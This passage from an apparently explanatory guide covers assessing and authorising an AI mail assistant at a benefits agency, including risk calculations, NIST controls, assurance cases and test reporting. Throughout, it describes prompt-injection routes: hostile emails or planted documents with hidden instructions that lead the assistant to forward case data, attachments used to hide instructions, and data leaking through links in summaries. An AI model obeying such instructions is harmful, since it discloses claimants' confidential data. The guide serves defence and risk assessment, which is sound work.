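The inputs are historical data on attacks without AI, scores on two tests of AI hacking ability, and expert judgements of what those scores imply. For the ransomware scenario against small businesses, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and the process took weeks or months.

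Two features of the method would have helped with the mail assistant. First, the experts estimate the chance of success at each step given that the attacker succeeded at the previous one, instead of treating the steps as independent. Second, each round of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about others. Mixing experts within a round would average out their differences and make the final range too narrow.

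The output is a range of expected yearly losses for each scenario. Nobody has compared these ranges with actual losses, and the checks that Murray and colleagues made are not very reassuring. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

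For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model that simulated five experts. In the one scenario where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the historical data.

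Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see where they disagree, which is harder with words like "moderate". The figures are also out of date, because the AI systems treated as state of the art date from 2025. An agency can still use the elicitation procedure to estimate the number of attackers and the damage. For anything the agency can test, such as the model's failure rate, a test is better evidence than an expert's guess.

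#### Looking for missing scenarios

An event tree covers a single initiating event, but Kaplan and Garrick's first question concerns everything that can happen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, focuses mainly on that question. Its framework is for general-purpose AI systems and harms to society as a whole, and it deliberately covers many risks in less detail instead of a few in depth.

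The assessor goes through four kinds of *aspect*: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. For each aspect, the assessor imagines it at its highest plausible level, keeps the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers harm from both incompetence and competence. The mail assistant might misread an address, or it might be so good at finding related cases that it collects far more data than an attacker asked for. An event tree that starts with a hostile email would miss the misread address.

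Each harm then becomes a *risk pathway*, a chain of steps from the aspect to the damage. In one of the framework's examples, which is close to the mail assistant's case, an attacker plants a document in a collection that an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, and the planted text leads it to forward confidential data. The agency could add a similar pathway for instructions that lie dormant in a case note.

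The assessor estimates the chance of each step from the available evidence. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor would consider how closely the test resembled real use, then record the 30% as partial evidence for that step. The final likelihood goes into one of nine bands, most a factor of ten wide, from more than 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects.

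Wide bands are sensible for unprecedented disasters, whose probabilities cannot be estimated precisely, but they are too wide for the mail assistant. A 16.5% chance of a disclosure this year and a 99% chance both fall in the top band, so the framework's scale would not distinguish the first tree from the adaptive one. Taking the highest level also differs from ordinary PRA, which adds up the frequencies of separate scenarios. Ten separate routes to a disclosure, each with a frequency of 0.18 a year, have a combined frequency of 1.8 a year, but the highest level among them is the same as for one route.

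Validation is still at an early stage. The framework was revised after specialists reviewed it, but the workbook that implements it was an alpha version in its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues call the validation of estimates for rare events a significant hurdle, and accept that different assessors may not reach the same absolute risk levels. The framework is most useful to an agency for finding missing scenarios and recording assumptions, while the frequencies should come from other sources.

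#### Scoring individual predictions

The event tree uses the same model failure rate for every email. Shorthill and colleagues instead estimate reliability separately for each prediction, using Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE). DARE is for machine-learning models inside control systems, such as one that estimates the temperature of reactor fuel from sensor readings.

DARE assumes that a model deserves trust when its current input resembles its training data. The estimated success rate for a new input *x′* is

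*r*(*x′*) = *Q* × (1/*N*) Σ *K*(*x′*, *xᵢ*)

*Q* is the model's accuracy on its training data, and *K* measures how similar the new case is to each of the *N* nearest training examples, from 0 to 1. The full method compares the model's prediction as well as its input. For each sensor, the engineer sets the distance from a training example within which the model can reasonably be trusted. With the default settings, *K* falls to 0.2 at that distance. If *Q* is 0.95 and five nearby examples have an average similarity of 0.7, *r* is about 0.67. When *r* is below a chosen threshold, the control system ignores the prediction and uses a method that does not depend on machine learning.

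The researchers demonstrated DARE on simulated losses of coolant flow in an experimental reactor. They describe the work as a public demonstration, based on limited design and testing information, that does not fully reflect any real control system. They did not study how to choose the threshold. The formula does not guarantee that 67% of predictions with a score of 0.67 are correct, so an assessor should not assume it. To check, the team would have to collect many such predictions and count how many were correct.

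DARE suits sensors better than email. The distance between two temperatures or flow rates is obvious, but two emails can differ by one word and ask for opposite things. An attacker can also write a hostile email that gets a high score because it closely resembles an ordinary one. DARE could help the agency notice that the payslip classifier is receiving a new type of payslip, but it would not give a trustworthy failure rate for the mail assistant under attack.

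### Attackers' choices and the meaning of frequency

Every method above that produces a yearly loss requires an estimate of how often attacks occur. Past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones than past pipe bursts are, because a pipe is no more likely to burst when the backup pump is broken, whereas attackers look for weaknesses, share what they find and go where the reward is. The figure of 200 attacks a year partly depends on how good the agency's defences are, and it could rise to 2,000 the week after somebody publishes an attack email that works.

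This is the main objection to using PRA in security, and terrorism researchers studied it long before language models existed. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula behind several methods for deciding which US infrastructure to protect. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox argues that these methods can lead to poor decisions about defence spending, partly because the formula leaves out correlations between its terms and so can rank risks in the wrong order.

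Multiplying the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds can misrank risks when attackers know more than analysts about a system's defences. For example, an agency has two systems, and a successful attack on either does the same damage. There is a 50% chance that the first has a hole in its defences. Attackers will find out whether it does, will attack only if it does, and will always succeed. The agency's analysts do not know whether there is a hole, so they put the chance of attack and the chance of success at 0.5 each and multiply them to get 0.25. The true chance of a successful attack is 0.5, because attackers strike only when they will succeed. The second system faces an attack with probability 0.6, which succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever the attackers know, so its risk is 0.36. The analysts would therefore rank the second system as more dangerous, although the first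 is.

The mail assistant's first tree had the same kind of error. Better data about past attacks would not have fixed it, because the attackers act on knowledge that the analysts do not have.

#### Leaving out the frequency

One reply is to calculate the risk given an attack first and estimate the number of attacks later. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) do this in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*. They identify scenarios, assess consequences and vulnerability, and only then estimate how likely each threat is. For the mail assistant, the chance of a disclosure per attack is 0.09% in the first tree and 2.25% with adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker who can send 20 emails would have about a 37% chance of causing at least one disclosure if the attempts were independent.

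Testers can measure these figures, or something close to them, and they do not change when the number of attackers grows. But without an estimate of the threat, an official cannot tell a common attack from one that only a foreign intelligence service could carry out. A risk assessment that leaves out how often attacks occur therefore tends to exaggerate unlikely scenarios.

#### Bounding the answer

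Another reply is to calculate a few deliberately different cases instead of searching for one correct frequency. The mail assistant already has two, at 0.18 and 4.5 disclosures a year. A third would assume that attackers always use an encoding the outbound check cannot read, so the check stops nothing and the result is 45 a year. If the official would make the same decision in all three cases, nobody needs to settle which is right.

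The agency can also run the calculation backwards. At 2.25% per attack, about 44 adaptive attacks produce one expected disclosure. The official then only has to judge whether the agency is likely to receive more or fewer than 44 a year, which is easier than choosing between 150 and 200. However, bounding cases are limited by what the people who choose them can imagine, and the worst case may be bad enough to rule out every useful system. The assessor should explain what an attacker would have to know and do for each case to happen.

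#### Modelling the attacker's response

The most ambitious reply is to model the attacker's choice. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox favours two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best after that response. This is a simple form of game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide.

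Suppose attackers can hide instructions either in an email's attachment, which succeeds 2.25% of the time, or in its body, which succeeds 0.5% of the time. They make 200 attempts a year, all using attachments, and cause 4.5 disclosures. The agency then improves its handling of attachments so that only 0.1% of these attacks succeed. A tree that assumes the attackers will keep using attachments predicts 0.2 disclosures a year. A two-level model predicts that they will switch to the body of the email and cause one disclosure a year. The improvement is still worthwhile, but the first prediction exaggerates its benefit.

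A model of how attackers will respond requires information about their goals, knowledge and available methods, and the agency has to guess most of it. Assuming that attackers respond perfectly usually overstates the risk, since many copy whatever they find online. That assumption also cannot account for a method that nobody at the agency has thought of.

For most authorisations, combining the first two replies is probably enough. The package should give the chance of a disclosure per attack or per attacker, measured against attackers who adapt, and the yearly frequency of disclosures for several stated numbers of attacks. A game-theoretic model is worth the extra work when the agency expects a change in its defences to move attackers from one route to another. PRA is still useful under these conditions because it requires the agency to write down each assumption, but the figure of 0.18 a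 year depends on those assumptions and should not be read as a forecast.

### Converting the frequency to a NIST level

Many agencies will still have to enter the result on the five-level scale in NIST's guide to risk assessment. The guide attaches yearly frequencies to the levels for errors, accidents and natural events, but not for attacks. An assessor who borrows them for the mail assistant gets this:

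| Level | Frequency | Mail assistant estimates at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | More than 100 times a year | None |
| High | 10 to 100 times a year | 45, if the outbound check stops nothing |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 times a year | 4.5, with adaptive attackers |
| Low | Less than once a year, but more than once in ten years | 0.18, and 0.32 at the top of its interval |
| Very Low | Less than once in ten years | 0.04, at the bottom of the interval |

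Converting frequencies to levels discards a good deal of information. Frequencies of 0.11 and 0.95 a year are both Low, so an improvement that prevented nearly nine in ten disclosures might not change the level. A much smaller improvement, from 1.05 to 0.95, would move the system from Moderate to Low. The interval of 0.04 to 0.32 crosses a boundary between levels, but the form has space for only one. The official also cannot tell from a rating of Low whether the attackers adapted.

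The guide's procedure for attacks can give a different answer from the same numbers, because it rates the likelihood that an attack starts separately from the likelihood that it causes harm. At 200 attacks a year, the likelihood of a start is Very High. The likelihood of harm is Very Low for both trees, because chances of 0.09% and 2.25% would both count as "highly unlikely". The guide's table combines Very High and Very Low into an overall likelihood of Low. Both trees therefore get the same rating, although the adaptive tree gives 25 times as many disclosures as the first. If the impact is High, this procedure also rates the overall risk as Low, whereas using the frequency of 4.5 disclosures a year would make it Moderate.

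An assessor who must enter a level should therefore write the frequency, its range and the assumed attacker beside it, and state which of the two routes produced the level.

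## Documenting the evidence for the assessor

The benefits agency now has test results for the mail assistant and a range of estimates for yearly disclosures. The owner has to put these into the authorisation package, but none of its standard documents has a space for a failure rate. The control assessor then has to trace each claim to the test that supports it.

Most of the evidence fits into documents already in the package. The security plan can state the robustness claim and the exact configuration it applies to. The test report can be attached to the assessment report. Each weakness the testers found, such as the six email scenarios that worked a quarter of the time, either becomes a POA&M entry or goes to the official as residual risk.

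If a scan of the surrounding software produces a high or critical finding, DoD expects administrators to fix the software and the team to retest the model, in case the fix has affected it. The scans are weak evidence of robustness because they look mainly for known software flaws, and could find nothing wrong with a model that follows the instructions in every hostile email. Under the same guide, authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, but they should consider its performance figures when they judge the risk.

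### Control codes as headings for evidence

Assessors work through a package one control at a time, so they will find robustness evidence most easily if the owner files it under control codes. The most detailed text so far from NIST's AI overlay project is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. It gives draft guidance for 11 controls and lists another 48 that NIST may add. One of its two example systems screens job applications and, like the agency's payslip classifier, takes its input from members of the public.

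The mail assistant is an agent, and NIST plans a separate volume for agents, but several of the codes suit it:

| Control | Guidance in the January outline | Evidence to file for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | Organisations define metrics that a model should meet before deployment | The pass mark, the date the agency set it, and the result |
| SA-11(2), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | Developers keep their list of threats current and track weaknesses in the model, data and tools | The attack classes considered, the routes into and out of the system, and the failure events |
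| CA-8, penetration testing | None; NIST only names the control | The adaptive attackers' report, with their hours, methods and successes |
| SI-10, input validation | None; NIST only names the control | How many hostile emails the inbound filter misses and how many honest ones it blocks |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Protect information about the model and its training data | How often the outbound check misses case data |
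| AC-6, least privilege | Give people, services and AI agents only the access they need | The assistant's permissions, and the results of attempts to exceed them |

SA-15(1) and SA-11(2) are not in NIST's moderate baseline, the standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do moderate harm. An owner who starts from that baseline has to add them, or the package will have no obvious heading for the pass mark or the threat model.

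SA-15(1) comes closest to a robustness requirement. NIST expects organisations to deploy a model only if it meets the quality metrics they have defined. But NIST specifies no robustness metric or value for this or any other control in the outline. The only parameter it fills in is when to scan for vulnerabilities. An agency could therefore satisfy the draft text with a very lenient threshold, or with a metric that has little to do with its own risk.

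NIST also suggests using the metrics as benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. This is too narrow for the mail assistant, because a model can resist nearly all stored attacks and still fail against nearly all adaptive ones, as Nasr and colleagues showed. The agency's metric should include every element of a robustness claim, including the attacker's budget.

NIST assumes that the same metrics apply whether an organisation builds its own model or buys one. An agency that buys a model, however, needs a contract that obliges the vendor to supply the test results or allow the tests. DoD advises its organisations to write their cybersecurity standards into contracts.

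The overlays are behind schedule. NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had postponed the first two volumes to April–June 2026, and it planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the newest overlay text. A later draft may appear under either of the project's names, COSAiS or COSIS.

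An owner who cites "the NIST AI overlay" at the end of 2026 is citing a discussion document. Organisations may use whichever of its suggestions apply to them. An assessor cannot penalise a system merely for departing from the document, but can reasonably ask why the owner left out a control that seems relevant.

### Connecting the evidence in an assurance case

A list of satisfied controls does not show that the controls are sufficient together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) from DoD, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, describes how separate reviews can each approve a system that has a serious flaw. In its example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and never try slightly altered inputs that make the model err. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, without realising that a hostile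 input could make the robot move dangerously. Because the testers write about threats and exploits and the board writes about hazards and mishaps, neither is likely to spot the gap by reading the other's report.

One proposal is for developers to present the evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a claim about the system is true. The main claim is that the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk while it operates within its defined scope. Developers divide this into narrower claims and decide in advance what evidence each one needs and who will review it. They then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case. The evidence can include tests, audits, inspections and simulations. Much of it can come from reports that the organisation already has to produce, which saves developers from repeating tests for different offices.

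For the mail assistant, the security part of the case might claim that hostile email does not create an unacceptable risk of disclosure. This depends on four narrower claims:

- The testers covered every route by which case data can leave the agency. The evidence is a list of the assistant's tools and connections, plus the assessor's own attempts to get data out by other routes.
- The hired attackers were at least as capable as the attackers the agency expects. The evidence is their experience, the hours they spent and the information they had.
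- The agency is running the version that the testers attacked. The evidence is the configuration record and the vendor's written promise to announce changes.
- At the measured failure rate, the yearly risk is within the agency's tolerance. The evidence is the risk calculation, with its range and its assumptions about attackers.

If any of these claims is false, the main claim has no support. An assessor could mark every control in the earlier table satisfied even if the second claim were false, because a penetration test by beginners would still satisfy the control. The argument also helps when the system changes. If the vendor replaces the model, the third claim fails and the measured rate in the fourth no longer applies, but the agency can keep its list of routes.

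Kapusta and colleagues do not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe test methods. They acknowledge that organisations need more detail to apply the framework. They also report no trial of it, so their expectation that it will speed up deployment is untested.

An assurance case can also be persuasive without being sound, especially since the people who write it usually want the system approved. The assessor can guard against this by asking how each narrower claim could be false even if all the evidence for it is genuine. The first claim, for example, might be false because the assistant can send calendar invitations, which nobody thought to list as a way for data to leave.

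### Rules for reporting tests

NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, is the closest thing to a US government standard for reporting such tests. CAISI wrote it for organisations that deploy AI, developers and outside evaluators, and describes its practices as preliminary. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting a confidence interval or standard error and considering whether results are comparable and whether they hold outside the test. Executive Gov also lists recommendations on controlling costs, preventing cheating and taking care over internet access.

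For the mail assistant, the first recommendation means that "3%" should never appear without its interval. The report should also state whether the interval covers only the 50 scenarios or similar ones too, a distinction NIST makes in AI 800-3. Comparability matters if the agency tests two models, because the results will mean little if one had a longer time limit or an extra tool. Internet access matters because an assistant that can browse during a test might find a published copy of the attack set or send a test message to a real person.

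NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, builds on the draft and, like it, covers only automated tests of models. It includes advice on debugging these tests, which can change the result. Suppose the mail server had crashed in 60 of the agency's 600 runs and the testers had counted those as failed attacks. The 18 successes would have come from only 540 valid runs, a rate of 3.3% instead of 3.0%. The report should therefore state how many runs the testers discarded or repeated, and why.

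Neither document specifies which tests an agency needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) summarises a draft method for working this out, which NIST published in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to build an assessment from "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. At the benefits agency, an Event might be a week of attacks by hired testers, and a Tool might be the software that searches for leaked case data. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

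The method is flexible enough to cover almost any AI system, so following it proves little by itself. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, warns that an organisation may prove it carried out an assessment without proving that it assessed the right risk. The assessor should be able to match each test to a failure event in the security plan, and each failure event to at least one test.

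### A robustness statement for the mail assistant

An authorising official is unlikely to read the results of every scenario, so the owner should summarise them on one page and attach the full results. The example below uses invented figures. It includes the earlier test of 600 runs, on the assumption that the testers had switched off the inbound filter and the outbound check, as the risk calculation requires.

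| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, no more than 40% of attackers of the kind described below cause the failure event within 20 emails |
| Failure event | At least one item from a case record reaches an unauthorised recipient outside the agency, by any route, within 24 hours of the assistant processing a hostile email |
| Version | Mail assistant 3.1, with the model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and permissions listed in annex A of the security plan |
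| Attacker | Writes in English or Spanish, knows how the filters work, cannot see the model's weights, and learns only from replies and any data that arrives |
| Main test | 9 to 20 November 2026. Ten separate teams attacked a full copy of the system with all safeguards on. Each had five working days and up to 20 emails |
| Main result | 1 team in 10 succeeded (10%; 95% interval 2% to 40%) |
| Supporting tests | 50 prepared scenarios, each run 12 times. Safeguards off: 18 successes in 600 runs (3.0%; 95% interval 0.7% to 5.3%). Safeguards on: 2 successes in 600, both from one scenario (0.3%; upper limit about 2%) |
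| Judging | Software searched for the unique string in each invented case record, and a person read everything that arrived |
| Effect on honest mail | The filters wrongly held back 60 of 5,000 ordinary emails (1.2%) |
| Not tested | Other languages, instructions that take effect after 24 hours, attacks by staff, attackers with a private copy of the model, and more than 20 emails per attacker |
| Open weakness | The successful team hid its instructions in an attachment. POA&M item 14 covers the repair, which will need a new test |
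| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or as soon as the model, instructions, filters, tools or permissions change |

The 40% in the claim and the 0.3% lower down describe the same version with the same safeguards, but they measure different things. The 0.3% is the share of prepared emails that worked. The 40% is an upper limit on the share of attackers who would succeed given 20 attempts and time to learn from their failures. An owner who quoted only the 0.3% would mislead the official, even though the figure is accurate. The interval of 2% to 40% is wide because there were only ten teams, and the official can ask for more teams if the decision depends on a narrower interval.

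In the supporting tests, 18 of the prepared attacks worked with the safeguards off and only 2 worked with them on, which shows how much the agency relies on them. If the filter misses 30% of hostile emails, the outbound check misses 10% of disclosures, and the two fail independently, the expected number of successes with both on is 18 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.54. Two successes are too few to show whether the safeguards fail together, but they are a reason to check.

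Owners will be most tempted to shorten the list of untested conditions, which an assessor can't reconstruct from the results. A short list may mean that the testing was thorough or that the owner missed some conditions, so the assessor should compare it with the threat model filed under SA-11(2).

### What an assessor should send back

An assessor should send back evidence that nobody can interpret, but not evidence that is merely unfavourable. A team that succeeds against the mail assistant is a finding for the official to weigh. The following problems are different, because they leave the official unable to tell what the result means:

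- The owner gives a rate without the number of attempts. The assessor should ask how many attempts each attacker had, what feedback they received, and whether the rate is per email or per attacker.
- The vendor's score is for another version of the model. It may have helped the agency choose a product, but it can't support a claim about the system now awaiting authorisation. The owner should obtain written confirmation of which version the vendor tested and which one it is running, or test again.
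- The testers left out the deployed safeguards, or set them differently. The package needs a result for the complete system as well as one with the safeguards off.
- Nobody tried an adaptive attack. The owner should commission one from people who know how the defences work. If that is impossible, the owner should limit the claim to stored attacks and list adaptive ones as untested.
- The agency chose the pass mark after seeing the results. The assessor should ask for a dated record of the original threshold, and if there is none, the report should give the result without calling it a pass.

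Some gaps in the evidence will remain because the vendor refuses to cooperate or the agency runs out of time. The assessor should describe these gaps in the assessment report instead of accepting weak substitutes. If a system lacks adequate evidence, DoD also requires its owner to record the deficiencies in the POA&M.

### When another organisation can reuse the evidence

If a housing agency wants to use the same mail assistant, it could rely on the benefits agency's package to issue its own authorisation to use. DoD calls this sharing *reciprocity* and encourages it because it saves organisations from repeating each other's tests and paperwork. The receiving organisation still has to review the test results, the authorisation documents, the acquisition records and how the developers worked, and check that they meet the security objectives of the new use.

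The evidence on the model's origin, its software inventory and the vendor's servers should be the same for both agencies, provided that they use the same version and service. The failure rate transfers only if each element of the robustness claim still applies, or differs in a way that cannot help the attacker. An upper limit on the failure rate measured with 20 emails per attacker also covers an agency that allows only 10, because an attacker can't do better with fewer attempts. It does not cover an agency that allows 50, gives the assistant an extra tool or receives mail in French.

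The risk calculation transfers least of all. The housing agency may attract different attackers, and its files may include the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, so a single disclosure could do far more harm.

A small test can show whether the two systems behave alike. The housing agency could run the six weak scenarios 12 times each, using its own invented files and with the safeguards off. If the systems are equally vulnerable, attacks should succeed in about 18 of the 72 runs. A very different number would mean that the benefits agency's rate does not apply and the housing agency needs a full test. A similar number would be reassuring only about those six scenarios. Any attack the original testers missed would still threaten both agencies and every other agency that relied on the same report.

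The housing agency needs the hostile emails to run this check. The benefits agency may be reluctant to share them, because they are working attacks and a leak would help real attackers, but it can restrict access to named testers. If it withholds them, the housing agency has to accept the result without checking it or write its own attacks.

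## Deciding whether to authorise

The risk calculation's two main estimates for the mail assistant are 0.18 disclosures of case data a year if attackers behave as they did in the test, and 4.5 if they learn which emails work. The official has to authorise the system, refuse it, or authorise it with conditions. No general rule defines how many disclosures a year are acceptable, so somebody has to set a limit.

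### What the official answers for

At DoD, officials are not responsible for a model's performance but should take its performance figures into account. This rule is easy to apply in most cases. If the assistant sends a tenth of ordinary mail to the wrong team, the managers of the benefits service have to decide whether the assistant is worth having. The rule is harder to apply when the model follows the instructions in 3% of hostile emails, because that rate is both a measure of performance and part of the risk calculation. The official does not have to lower the rate, but is responsible for accepting the disclosures that result from it.

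DoD sets no single standard of evidence, and it lets each of its organisations choose its own risk tolerance within department policy. That tolerance can depend on the mission, the maturity of the system and the harm a failure would cause. Two officials could therefore read the same package, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the guide. However, an owner may not use tailoring of the controls to take on unmanageable risks or skip steps, and a system with too little evidence can get only a limited ATO with conditions.

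Officials also depend on whoever supplies the figures. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026), the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies in early 2026 for a common test harness, software that would run the same tests, including adversarial ones, on any vendor's model. Officials would then rely less on vendors' own scores, but they would still have to decide what score was good enough.

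### Four ways to set a limit

#### A fixed frequency

Aviation regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than one in a billion per flight hour. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four levels. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, the lowest level requires it to fail on fewer than 10% of demands and the highest on fewer than 0.01%. The mail assistant's outbound check, which misses 10% of disclosures, would fall just short of the lowest level.

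A fixed frequency limit requires a precisely defined event, a failure process that stays much the same over time, and a way to show that the system meets it. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the figure from records of how often parts fail. They do not have such records for software, so aviation regulators require developers to follow stricter procedures for writing and checking code where a failure would be worse. An official who applied the one-in-a-billion limit to a language model would lack the methods that engineers use to show that an aircraft meets it.

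In aviation the regulator sets the limit, and for an authorisation the agency's senior leaders can set one as part of their risk tolerance. They should set it before the tests, for the same reason that testers should fix a pass mark in advance.

#### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test engineers call ALARP. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

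To apply ALARP, the agency needs to put a price on each precaution and on the harm it prevents. Suppose an allow-list, which blocks messages to unapproved recipients, costs $60,000 a year and prevents nine in ten disclosures. At the earlier average of $147,500 per disclosure, it would save about $24,000 a year against ordinary attackers and $597,000 against adaptive ones. If the attackers are ordinary, a plain comparison of costs and benefits would reject the allow-list, but ALARP might still require it, because a cost two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. Both tests would require it if the attackers are adaptive.

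The system owner has an interest in claiming that no further precaution is practicable, so somebody independent has to challenge that claim. In British safety law this is the job of the regulator and ultimately the courts, and in an authorisation it is the job of the assessor and the official. ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, since otherwise an agency could accept a very large risk because every precaution was expensive.

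#### Comparison with the system being replaced

French railways have long used the principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. An agency can set such a limit from its own records. Suppose caseworkers who sort the mail by hand send case data to the wrong outside recipient six times a year. The assistant's 4.5 disclosures might then look like an improvement.

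The comparison is unfair. The assistant's figure of 4.5 covers only attacks, so the agency would have to add its ordinary mistakes. The caseworkers' figure of six includes only reported errors. A caseworker's mistake also usually exposes one claimant, while an assistant that can search every case might expose thousands. The method works only if the agency counts the same failures in the same way for the assistant and the caseworkers, and compares how much harm each failure does.

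#### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced models mostly use *capability thresholds*. Once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving serious help with cyberattacks, the developer has to apply stricter safeguards. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider thresholds for the risk itself, defined by how likely and how severe a harm is. They recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. They also argue that regulators should ultimately define acceptable risk, although companies set their own thresholds for now.

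A similar rule covering the mail assistant might require an allow-list for any assistant that can read mail from strangers, open every case and send data out, whatever its measured failure rate. An assessor can check whether a system meets this rule without estimating a probability, although somebody still has to judge which combinations of permissions are dangerous.

### The mail assistant against a limit of 0.1

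Suppose that before the tests, the head of the benefits agency, advised by the risk executive, set a limit of 0.1 disclosures a year. That is one disclosure every ten years on average, or about a 9.5% chance of at least one in any year. The assistant exceeds the limit, so the owner proposes three changes. Engineers could retrain the model so that it follows the instructions in half as many hostile emails. They could replace the outbound check with an allow-list that misses 1% of attempted disclosures instead of 10%. Or they could remove the forwarding tool.

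| Change | Disclosures a year, ordinary attackers | Disclosures a year, adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| Halve the model's failure rate | 0.09 | 2.25 |
| Allow-list | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| Retraining and allow-list | 0.009 | 0.225 |
| Remove the forwarding tool | None by this path | None by this path |

Either retraining or the allow-list brings the estimate under the limit for ordinary attackers, but the two together still leave more than twice the limit for adaptive attackers. The official therefore has to choose which column to use, and the adaptive column is the prudent choice because anybody can email the agency and attackers can share what works. An owner who reported only the 0.09 disclosures a year expected from ordinary attackers would seem to have met the limit, although the same change leaves 2.25 a year once attackers adapt.

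The figure of 0.09 is not convincing even for ordinary attackers. The earlier simulation gave a range of roughly 0.03 to 0.5 disclosures a year for the unchanged system. Halving those values gives 0.015 to 0.25, a range that includes the limit. The agency should decide in advance whether the limit applies to the central estimate or to the top of the range. If the agency knows the allow-list's miss rate as precisely as it knew the old check's, the range with the allow-list would be about 0.003 to 0.05, which is entirely below the limit.

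The allow-list leaves a fifth as many disclosures as retraining does, in both columns. This ratio depends on the 1% miss rate but not on the number of attacks the agency receives, because that number multiplies both results. An attacker who has taken over a clinic's mailbox may already be on the list, so the testers should include attacks from such mailboxes. To show at 95% confidence that the list misses fewer than 1% of attempts, they would need 299 independent attempts without a miss.

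The estimates for retraining also assume that it halves the failure rate for future emails. That is optimistic, since adaptive attacks defeated nearly every trained model that Nasr and colleagues tested.

If the engineers remove the forwarding tool, the official needs none of these estimates for this path, because hidden text cannot make the assistant use a tool it does not have. But the failure event covers every route, and the assistant would still write summaries for caseworkers. A summary could contain a web link with case data in the address, and the data would reach the attacker's server when somebody clicked the link or a mail program loaded a preview. The engineers would also have to remove links from the summaries. Removing the forwarding tool would lose the agency some of the assistant's benefit, since caseworkers would have to forward mail to clinics and tribunals by hand.

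### An authorisation with conditions

The official can reject the system as proposed and still authorise most of it. The ATO might run until 31 May 2027, when the robustness statement expires, on these terms:

- The forwarding tool stays off. The assistant places each email and its summary in an internal queue, and a caseworker forwards them.
- The assistant can connect to the vendor's model service but to nothing else on the internet, and software removes links from its summaries.
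- The assistant can open at most five case files for each email.
- If the model, instructions, filters, tools or permissions change, the assistant stops work until the official has reviewed the change.
- The POA&M lists the allow-list and a new test by adaptive attackers, each with an owner and a date.

An early expiry date could not replace these terms, because it would reduce the expected number of disclosures but not their rate. If the full system ran for six months at 4.5 disclosures a year, the agency could expect 2.25 disclosures, and the rate would still be 45 times the limit.

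The official should also state what would justify turning the forwarding tool on. With retraining and the allow-list in place, the adaptive estimate is 0.225 disclosures a year. To reach 0.1, another safeguard would have to stop at least 56% of these, since 1 − 0.1/0.225 ≈ 0.56. Requiring a caseworker to approve each message before it is sent might achieve that. To check, testers could plant messages containing another claimant's data among the ordinary ones and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they caught all six in a test of six independently planted messages, the testers could say with 95% confidence that caseworkers catch at least 60%, because 0.6⁶ is just under 0.05. Caseworkers who know about a test will probably be more careful than after months of routine approvals, so the testing should continue after the tool is turned on.

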